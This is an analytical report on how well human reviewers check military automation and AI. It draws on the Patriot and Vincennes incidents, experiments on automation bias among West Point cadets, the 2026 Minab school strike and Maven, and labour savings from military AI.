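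Bainbridge's other irony is that the person has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is hardest, but has little chance to maintain the skill because the machine does the job the rest of the time. On an Air France flight in 2009, inconsistent speed readings made the autopilot switch off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and apparently failed to recognise the stall, despite the computer's warnings. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita attribute this partly to a confusing flood of alerts and partly to pilots' dependence on automation. A Military Times opinion article, *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), applies the same reasoning to weapons, arguing that a person whose only function is to approve a machine's actions is a design failure rather than a safeguard, because the person's attention and skill both decline.

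Many reviewers never had the skill to check the machine's output. Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, wrote for West Point's Modern War Institute that armies will rarely pair a machine with someone expert enough to audit it. He expects users without that expertise either to reject the output or to defer to it. If a reviewer always defers, *d* and *f* are both zero, and the check takes time without changing the output.

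The machine's error rate may also depend on how much people trust it. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, published in War on the Rocks, cites evidence that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front, though later research found the link between safety equipment and risk-taking more complicated. A commander who trusts a targeting tool might similarly use it on doubtful cases that its designers never tested, which would raise *m*.

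Better machines can make people worse at checking them. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin infer that higher accuracy increases the bias. Because the comparison is between steady and varying accuracy, it is stronger evidence that consistency makes people relax than that a rise in accuracy from 95 to 99 percent does, though consistency and high accuracy usually go together.

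This effect could cancel a small improvement in accuracy. Suppose developers cut the error rate from 5 to 4 percent and the reviewer, now more relaxed, catches 20 percent of errors instead of 40. The share of outputs with an uncaught error rises from 3 to 3.2 percent. A larger improvement outweighs the effect. At an error rate of 2 percent, fewer errors get through than before even if the reviewer catches none. A more accurate machine with an inattentive reviewer may well be safer, but the reviewer contributes little to that safety.

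Some people err in the other direction, through algorithm aversion. They reject a machine's output even though it is more reliable than the alternative, which raises *f*. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites earlier research which found that people distrust a machine more after seeing it fail, even if it is normally very reliable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that overseers can introduce inaccuracies and biases. It treats catching the machine's errors as a lower standard than appropriate reliance, in which the person also leaves correct outputs alone. Most discussion of human safeguards concerns only the lower standard.

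### Patriot crews in 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects and identifies targets, and a computer at the control station then manages the launch, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks threats, and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, it fires on anything that meets set criteria unless a person stops it.

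During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. They also shot down one American and one British fighter, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. A Patriot battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which responded by bombing a radar. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called the friendly fire rate of 18 percent of engagements unacceptable. The percentage is very imprecise because it is based on only two out of eleven engagements. It also isn't the *m* in the formula, because it excludes every aircraft that the batteries tracked and correctly left alone.

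Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that in some of these incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the engagement without catching that the system had misidentified the track. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because a crew has very little time to decide about a ballistic missile. Critics said that training stressed rote drills over judgment. Crews had learned to react quickly and engage early. They had also learned to trust the Patriot, partly because of its success in the 1991 Gulf War.

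The officers controlling Patriot fire had also lost practice. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said they had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air had "atrophied". Breaking Defense quotes a 2017 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s. Hawley wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated system.

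Equipment problems contributed to these errors, along with the crews' state of mind. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that crews should have played a larger part in choosing targets. But the board also found, as SpaceNews reported, that the equipment for telling friend from foe performed poorly and that nobody could combine the Patriot's radar picture with data from other sensors. However alert a crew is, it has little to check the computer's classification against without a second source of information. More authority might have made such a crew hesitate more often, but it would not have helped the crew identify friendly aircraft.

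### USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and missiles. Writers on automation disagree about what Aegis did. The Stanley Center says it misidentified the airliner as a fighter and the crew trusted it too much. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say it correctly identified the aircraft as civilian but the crew failed to recognise this. The official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), supports neither version.

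Aegis did not identify the type of aircraft, and its radar operators couldn't tell a large aircraft from a small one. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his comments on the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types, and that this remained a matter for human judgment. When the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force shared with airlines, an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy".

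The mistaken belief that the airliner was a fighter began with a transponder code. Aircraft answer radio queries with codes, and the ship's intelligence linked one military code to Iranian F-14 fighters. A sailor saw that code on his display and announced an F-14. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. His equipment received replies from a particular area, which he had to move by hand, and he had left it near the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. The main system recorded only the airliner's actual code, a type that both civilian and military aircraft use.

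A second false report was about the aircraft's altitude. In the last minute before the captain fired, the sailor who coordinated tactical information reported several times that the aircraft was descending. Other crew members later recalled it flying at about 7,800 feet and 445 knots, but the ship's tapes recorded it climbing at about 12,000 feet and around 380 knots. Investigators established that it never descended before the missiles hit it.

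The crew of the Vincennes was under great strain because it was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn had made the ship heel over. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. Investigators called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which the men had become convinced that they faced an F-14 and unconsciously fitted the evidence to that belief.

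Several people had chances to correct the error. One officer stood up and called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. The captain of the nearby USS Sides saw an altitude of about 11,000 feet and judged that the aircraft was no threat. On the Vincennes, the officer advising Rogers on air threats had a console that would have shown the climb at a glance, but he passed on the reports of descent without looking at it. The ship's large shared screens didn't help because they couldn't display altitude in real time.

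Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin use the case as an example of algorithm aversion. It fits the second half of the formula, since people replaced correct information with their own wrong version, but it was hardly aversion in the usual sense. Aegis never identified the aircraft as an airliner, so the crew had no such finding to reject, and the sailor who reported the descent seems to have believed he was reading it off his screen. Telling him to trust the machine more would have made little difference, because he thought he was already relying on it. The crew also believed the stray code, which was machine output, too readily. The Stanley Center is therefore right that misplaced trust in equipment played a part, but wrong about what Aegis itself did.

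Senior officers disagreed about whether accurate reports would have saved the airliner. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that altitude alone would have settled the matter. The aircraft was still heading for the ship from a military airfield during a battle, and it had not answered any warnings. It is also unclear whether Aegis would have spared the flight if it had been firing automatically, because that would have depended on the criteria the crew had set for an aircraft it had labelled an assumed enemy.

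The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry cleared the crew of negligence and assigned part of the responsibility to Iran. Those conclusions deserve some caution because American officers were judging an American ship. The findings about altitude and codes are more solid, since they come from the ship's own recordings and witnesses on the Sides confirmed them.

### Army and Navy habits compared

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the two accidents because the weapons work so similarly. Both the Patriot and Aegis can have a person identify every track by hand, have the computer identify tracks, or have the computer alert a person who then decides whether to fire. Both can also fire by themselves while a person watches and can stop them. The two services used these options differently. The Army tended to use the automatic settings. The Navy assigned track identification to several qualified sailors,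 who could do it by hand even in an autonomous mode, and its training manuals warned them that equipment fails.

They conclude that an organisation can build a bias for or against the machine into its rules and training, and that neither approach prevents accidents. That seems right, but the comparison rests on one war and one incident, 15 years apart, and the Army and Navy had different jobs. The Army had built its habits around ballistic missiles, which leave almost no time for discussion. The Navy manual they quote dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes fired, so it is weak evidence of how that crew had trained.

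The manual warns sailors that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may be faulty. If time is short and no correct reply arrives, they must assume that the contact is an enemy. A crew following that rule is more likely to shoot if it distrusts the equipment, so human scepticism does not always lead to restraint.

Researchers also can't estimate *d* or *f* from accidents, because no public record shows how often Patriot crews stopped a wrong engagement, or how often Navy crews overruled a correct track without consequences. To estimate these values, researchers have to know the right answer in every case and record whether people followed the machine's advice.

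### Experiments with aircraft and advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. A guide showed them which wing and tail shapes to look for. They did five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback, then ten harder rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and could see only part of the aircraft.

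In each of these rounds, participants gave an answer and then, in most cases, received advice they could follow or ignore. The experimenters described the source of the advice as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. They also randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 percent for those with the least, rose to a peak of 25 percent, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this curve as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. People who had got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 percent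 of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score.

However, some of the advice was right, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily automation bias. The curve therefore shows how willing people were to defer, but not how often deferring was a mistake. The pattern is also weak, since the regressions explain only about 2 percent of the variation in who switched. A finding about people who had done badly in practice is more relevant to the formula. As their background in AI rose, their accuracy in using an algorithm's advice went from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. That suggests knowledge of AI can help people tell good advice from bad, as a reviewer must.

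Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin then gave the test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured bias and aversion using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could still work out the answer from the picture.

| Measure | Comparable civilians | West Point cadets |
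|---|---|---|
| Correct in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after advice of any kind | 23% | 14% |
| Followed wrong AI advice ("automation bias") | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Did not follow correct AI advice ("algorithm aversion") | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | 44.4% (229 of 516) |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong, after adjusting for other differences | 18.2% | 8.3% |

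The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. They also changed their answers a little over half as often overall, though the exact rates are unclear because the paper's summary tables give the 23 and 14 percent above, while its text gives 11.6 and 6.5 percent. The cadets paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was, changing their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when it was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not. The civilians changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 percent).

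The figures for algorithm aversion look much less reliable, because the percentages appear to cover every easy round with AI advice, including those in which the participant and the AI already agreed. A cadet who correctly said "enemy", heard the AI say "enemy" and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Each person did five easy rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easy rounds with advice for the cadets and 1,560 for the civilians. The table's totals are very close to this, at 516 and 1,592.

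A rough calculation supports this reading. If about half the advice was right, cadets received correct AI advice about 258 times and "rejected" it 229 times, or nearly nine times in ten. That is hard to believe, since they could identify most of the aircraft unaided, unless in many of those 229 cases they simply agreed with the advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. They still conclude that participants were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice, which the numbers don't seem to support.

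The 3.9 and 9.0 percent for automation bias have the same problem, because they include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The last row of the table is a better guide because it covers only rounds with wrong advice. The gap between the groups is just as large there.

### Does military education explain the difference?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest, but say they can't prove, that training may explain why West Point cadets were less willing than civilians to switch their answers. West Point teaches every cadet about AI and about making decisions with serious consequences, and the cadets scored higher on knowledge of AI. But they were also much better at the task before any advice arrived. The civilians as a group got 52 percent right, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing between two possible answers. Someone who is guessing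 has good reason to take advice from a source described as extensively tested. The civilians' greater willingness to switch may therefore reflect their difficulty identifying aircraft more than their attitude to machines.

The researchers adjusted for this in a regression that controlled for practice scores, background and trust in AI, age and sex, and the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60 percent lower. That is evidence that something besides skill made a difference. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, since a person who guesses will get four or five right almost one time in five. Adjusting for practice scores therefore removes only part of the effect of differences in skill.

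The regression also casts doubt on education as the explanation. If learning about AI protected the cadets, people with more AI background should have followed wrong advice less often, but the estimate showed no such effect. The regression tested only for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found earlier. Still, it links the advantage to being a cadet without showing why cadets have it.

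Timing is another possible explanation. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after many people had used chatbots that gave wrong answers confidently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin reply that identifying aircraft from pictures doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. This reply is more convincing about ability than about trust. Civilians in 2022 tended to agree that AI is more accurate than humans, while cadets in 2025 tended to disagree. Because every civilian answered in one year and every cadet in another, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of West Point from the effect of the year.

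The groups differed in other ways. West Point selects its students, all the cadets were at an American academy while the civilians came from nine countries, and 72 percent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 percent of the civilians. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited volunteered, and those who did earned a small amount of course credit. Testing new and final-year cadets in the same month, alongside students at a selective civilian university, would show much more about what the education does.

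Even a firm result would apply only loosely to a command post. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas officers using decision-support software usually see its recommendation first. The advice was wrong about half the time, so participants never saw the long run of correct outputs that makes a reviewer stop checking. The design could not detect errors of omission, and nobody was under fire. The measures of bias also left out the harder rounds, in which the picture hid a feature that participants needed to check the advice. Officers who approve targets may often lack such information too, and human approval did not prevent the strike that hit a school in Minab during the war with Iran.

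## How did a strike approved by people hit a school in Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of the naval base next door, and the US target database still listed it as military about ten years after a wall had separated the two. An analyst had noticed the change in 2019. Software later warned commanders that the intelligence was old, and they reportedly went ahead to save time. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of the evidence comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. They agree that the record was out of date but disagree on how much AI contributed.

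### The morning of the strike

Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. A reconstruction by the news agency AP found that staff at the school phoned parents and asked them to collect their children early. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), but witnesses give a later time. One father told the newspaper he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the front door for his two sons when the attack began. Both boys died. A teacher in the yard said the first missile hit at around 11:16 and a second less than a minute later, according to Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian deaths in war.

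Counts of the dead differ.

| Source | Total dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, October 2026 | At least 157, all identified by name | 123 |
| Prosecutor of Minab county, April 2026 | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Iranian state media, as AP reported | 168 | Not given |
| Iranian state media, as The Washington Post reported | At least 175 | "Many" |

The two lowest figures are the most reliable, because they rest on lists of names and nearly agree. The prosecutor announced his figure as a correction of the earlier total of 168. Some reports seem to have mistaken that total for the number of children. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites state media for a count of 168 children and 14 adults. Many accounts also call the school a girls' school, but the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls, and the school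 had separate floors for boys and girls.

### From naval base to school

The site was originally part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard navy base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence cut the building off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post dates the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to the following months. Watchtowers were removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Google Earth shows a play area by 2017. The base was still less than 100 yards away, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

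None of this was secret. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, and each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency responsible for this entry was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters in charge of the war. Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles and on China and North Korea. A routine comparison of old and new images could have caught the error years before the strike, when there was no time pressure.

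### The analyst's note

In 2019 one analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office had pointed to long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

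The analyst had done the hard part by recognising a school from above. But two computer systems then held contradictory descriptions of the building, and neither could correct the other. Linking the systems or copying the note across by hand would have solved the problem. A US official told AP that the discovery was not shared widely enough across the different staffs and agencies. Senator Kaine's office (2026) wrote to the Pentagon that officials continued to revalidate the school as a legitimate target after the analyst had raised concerns, and asked what formal procedure, if any, analysts have for reporting such concerns.

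The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. Old imagery can't be the whole explanation for the mistake, though most accounts treat it as a cause. A picture from about 2019 would have been taken after the wall went up and the play area appeared. If the figure is right, the old images already showed a school, and whoever relied on them either didn't look closely or trusted the database label over the picture.

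### Listing the target and ignoring the warnings

The New York Times reported that when the DIA passed its data to CENTCOM, the code attached to the school building marked it as a military target. Officers at CENTCOM then created the coordinates for the strike. What they thought the building was is less clear. One person told the Post that it was listed as a factory and was an approved target. Another knew that an arms depot in the same area was on the list, but couldn't say whether the two had been confused. Planners had added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, but a former senior defence official said he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list.

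The missiles apparently worked as intended. The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September that US forces had aimed at the school building rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. This is consistent with the building having been mislabelled. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime.

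There was at least one more chance to stop the strike. CNN reported on 7 July that senior officials had received messages warning that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (cited in Reed, 2026, *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre*). The alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development software, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Two of CNN's sources said commanders ignored the alerts for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

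The software correctly warned that the data was old, and people were wrong not to act on the warning. But the alert seems not to have mentioned a school. CNN's sources have not said how many proposed targets carried it. If most did, commanders had reason to doubt their whole list, and acting on the alert would have meant a lot of work or a delay. If only a few did, it is much harder to see why nobody took the time to check them. Either way, the alert was only advice, and the software evidently let a flagged target go forward without anyone looking at it again.

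### Who checked the target?

Every US target needs a legal review and a commander's approval, usually from a three-star general or admiral. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are also supposed to check it against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a report for the news site Semafor, describes a further review in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, when people check that each target is legitimate. If they notice something odd, they can have image-recognition software compare satellite pictures for changes.

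It isn't publicly known which of these checks took place. According to The Decoder, CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started "target vetting", an optional process that tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Three people familiar with the process told the Post that older targets may not have received an updated check, given the speed and scale of the operation. At the time of this reporting, it was also not publicly known who had approved the school as a target.

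A long chain of approvals offers less protection than it seems to if everyone consults the same record. Suppose each of three reviewers would miss a wrongly labelled target 30 percent of the time. If they investigate independently, all three miss it in 2.7 percent of cases (0.3 cubed), but if they all just read the database entry, they miss it every time. A lawyer can correctly conclude that a naval facility is a lawful target, and a commander can correctly weigh its military value, without either finding out that the building is a school. Albergotti's sources said much the same about the reviewers in the last two days, who would have had little reason for doubt unless they compared recent pictures with older ones.

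Lack of time is a weaker excuse than it first appears. The Decoder reported that the AI system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If checking a recent image took half an hour per target, checking them all would have taken 500 hours, or two eight-hour days for a little over 30 people. The half hour is a guess, and proper vetting takes longer, but a painted sports field is quick to spot. The New York Times reported that the two intelligence agencies have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts working at the regional commands. The building was not going to move, and the United States and Israel chose when the war would start, so commanders could have left unverified sites for the second day or the second week.

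### What did Maven do?

Five people told the Post that both the American and Israeli militaries were using Maven. During planning, the American system suggested targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also helped evaluate strikes afterwards. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was part of it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, confirmed only that his forces were using various "advanced AI tools" to sift data. He said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

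That establishes Maven's part in the campaign, but nobody has shown publicly that Maven suggested the school, ranked it highly or did anything beyond passing on the database entry. The former defence official who expected the site to be on an old list warned the Post against concluding that Maven or generative AI was involved. Albergotti's sources said that the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and that the Minab base would have been a "deliberate" target, which planners choose well in advance.

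Reports differ on the general division of labour between people and software. The Post reported that Maven issues coordinates, while The New York Times reported that CENTCOM officers created them for this strike. Both may be true if the officers were working in Maven. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested the 1,000 targets, but The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets and instead works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. It is also unknown whether the alerts about stale data appeared in Maven or only in another program. Knowing this would help establish whether a commander was misled by a clean, ranked list without the warnings or saw the warnings and went ahead anyway.

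Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first led Project Maven, told the Post he had argued since its early days that supplying "current and accurate data" was the biggest challenge. Software that relies on an outdated database will repeat the database's errors, probably faster and in a more convincing format.

### Human error or too much reliance on AI?

The published explanations put the blame in different places.

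| Account | Whose view it reports | Main causes | Part played by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, March | Officials and others briefed on the preliminary findings | Outdated DIA data that nobody double-checked | New technology unlikely to be the cause |
| Albergotti for Semafor, March | Former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign | Analysts missed changes in the images, or failed to record them | AI would probably have avoided the error |
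| Cohen for CNN, July | Three people familiar with the matter | Commanders bypassed warnings | The database gave the warnings |
| Bloomberg, September | Officials familiar with the unreleased Pentagon review | Outdated intelligence, wrong classification, compressed timelines, staffing cuts | People relied on AI too heavily |

Bloomberg's list comes from two summaries of its report. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) gives every item except the staffing cuts. Those appear in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter.

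Semafor's sources were right that the original mistake was human. The same kind of mistake happened long before Maven. In 1999, according to The New York Times, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three Chinese citizens.

Their claim that AI would probably have caught the change is more doubtful. Software that compares images might well have detected a new wall and a playground, and an internet search would have turned up the school. But later reporting showed that the main problem was a failure to act on warnings. An analyst noticed the change in 2019, but the note had no effect, and senior officials ignored an alert about old data. They could easily have ignored another warning. An automatic comparison would have had to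 run on every target, without waiting for a person to become suspicious, and its result would have had to reach the people approving the strike. A warning that the building now had a playground would at least have been more specific than the alert about old data, and so harder to dismiss.

The phrase "overreliance on AI" is vague, and the summaries of Bloomberg's report don't identify a particular output that somebody wrongly trusted. It could mean that Maven recommended the school and reviewers deferred to it, which would be automation bias in the usual sense. It could also mean that staff assumed the system had checked its own data, or that commanders counted on software to do work that analysts used to do by hand. Maven would have made a bad recommendation only in the first case. In the other two, people would have made the mistake by skipping a check they thought Maven made unnecessary.

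The Semafor and Bloomberg reports are therefore more compatible than their headlines suggest. People created the bad record, and fast software may have made the error less likely to be caught by producing more targets than they were prepared to verify. Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight on causes because they knew the review's findings, while Semafor's spoke less than three weeks after the strike and partly from general knowledge of how targeting works. Still, commanders have an interest in blaming the software, and its supporters have an interest in blaming the analysts. The best-supported explanation is the outdated record, the missing link between databases and the bypassed warnings. AI plausibly contributed, but nobody outside the Pentagon can judge how much until the review is published.

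### The unfinished inquiry

After a strike, the military normally does a "battle damage assessment" in three stages. Cohen reports that the first two, which cover whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target, were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened. According to CNN's three sources, the third stage almost always follows immediately after a noteworthy strike, but nobody had ordered it by early July.

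Officials disagree about why. One told CNN that a separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that it had to be independent of agencies that might have had a role in the strike. This is reasonable, since the DIA supplied the faulty data. One of CNN's sources said that both could have gone ahead together and that the Pentagon was in "damage control". The same source thought senior leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The agency's director later lost his job.

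The separate investigation, led by a general from outside CENTCOM, began in March. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that it would interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. The general submitted a report in April, and CENTCOM then held on to it. An unnamed US official told CNN that the delay was to allow further examination, because the failures went back years. CENTCOM also gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews, so commanders still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them.

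On 19 May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In June it emerged that the Pentagon might classify the findings, according to RSN's *Pentagon*. AP reported that senators had put a clause in the annual defence bill that would withhold much of Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until he handed over the unredacted report. On 13 July a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026) demanded the complete investigation and a plan to prevent another such strike.

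Trump's account has changed several times. In March he blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. In June, asked whether he would hold anyone accountable, he said "mistakes are made". In July he told Fox News he didn't think there could be a conclusive report.

In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November, although it had been nearly finished for months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) summarises that account. The report had apparently still not come out in early December. By contrast, after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened.

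### Cuts to the civilian-protection staff

Staffing cuts are among the easier causes on Bloomberg's list to document, because the Pentagon made many of them openly before the war. In 2022 it launched a programme to reduce civilian harm, partly by mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Hegseth also made deep cuts to the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office that Congress had ordered the Pentagon to create. Wes Bryant, a former targeting specialist who worked there, told AP that the cuts stopped the office from updating the "no-strike lists" of hospitals, schools and other protected sites.

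An accurate no-strike list would have given reviewers a separate record to check the target database against. No one can know whether the office would have added this school in time. Bryant himself says the list was already well known to be out of date while he was there. The cuts removed people who might have found the error in the target database, but they did not cause it, because the school's entry had been wrong for years before they began.

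They have also left fewer people to find out how often such errors happen. CENTCOM's civilian harm team has shrunk from ten people to one, officials told The Intercept (2026). Cooper told senators in May that there was one active investigation into civilian casualties from 13,629 munitions. That figure counts only the cases somebody decided to investigate, so it doesn't show how often strikes in Iran went wrong. The UN mission attributed a second unlawful strike in February, on a sports facility, to the United States, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). One of the officials who spoke to The Intercept asked how CENTCOM would get through hundreds of cases from Iran when its one remaining specialist had not yet finished those from Yemen.

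## How much labour does teaming save?

Software and autonomous machines can save a lot of labour on particular jobs, such as gathering data from many sources or steering an aircraft. There is much less evidence that armed forces end up needing fewer people. The best-known figure is that about 20 American soldiers using the Maven Smart System matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000, but the comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it leaves out the engineers who supported the software. With drones, commanders have mostly used the saved labour to fly more. When the US Navy cut its ships' crews, the remaining sailors worked longer hours and maintenance costs rose.

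### Twenty people against two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven. It reports that a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell, which many regard as the most efficient in American military history, "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

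Maven mainly puts information from separate systems on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS. Image-recognition models search drone and satellite pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target. After an analyst has checked the label, a user can select the target and see a ranked list of the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, compared by time, distance and fuel. Users send the request for approval up the chain of command through the same program, and analysts later use the program to record the damage. Staff can also use language models to ask questions about documents in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

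Most of the work that teaming replaces is clerical. Staff used to consult disconnected terminals and sometimes carried printouts from one to another. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that people moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who set up Project Maven, estimated in an interview that staff spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. His estimate was not a measurement, but it suggests how software could replace many people without taking over any of their decisions.

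Maven does some work that nobody did before. In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones sometimes filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. Software that searches such a backlog finds things people would have missed, but it doesn't save labour.

The comparison with 2003 has several weaknesses. The 20 people were taking part in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that begins with simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco doesn't say whether the two cells matched on speed, number of targets, accuracy or some other measure, and she gives no reference for either staff number. Her brief is about how the Army developed the software and draws on interviews and a visit to one exercise, so the comparison isn't a controlled test.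 Satellites and communications also improved a great deal in the 20 years between the two cells, and not all of that improvement was due to Maven.

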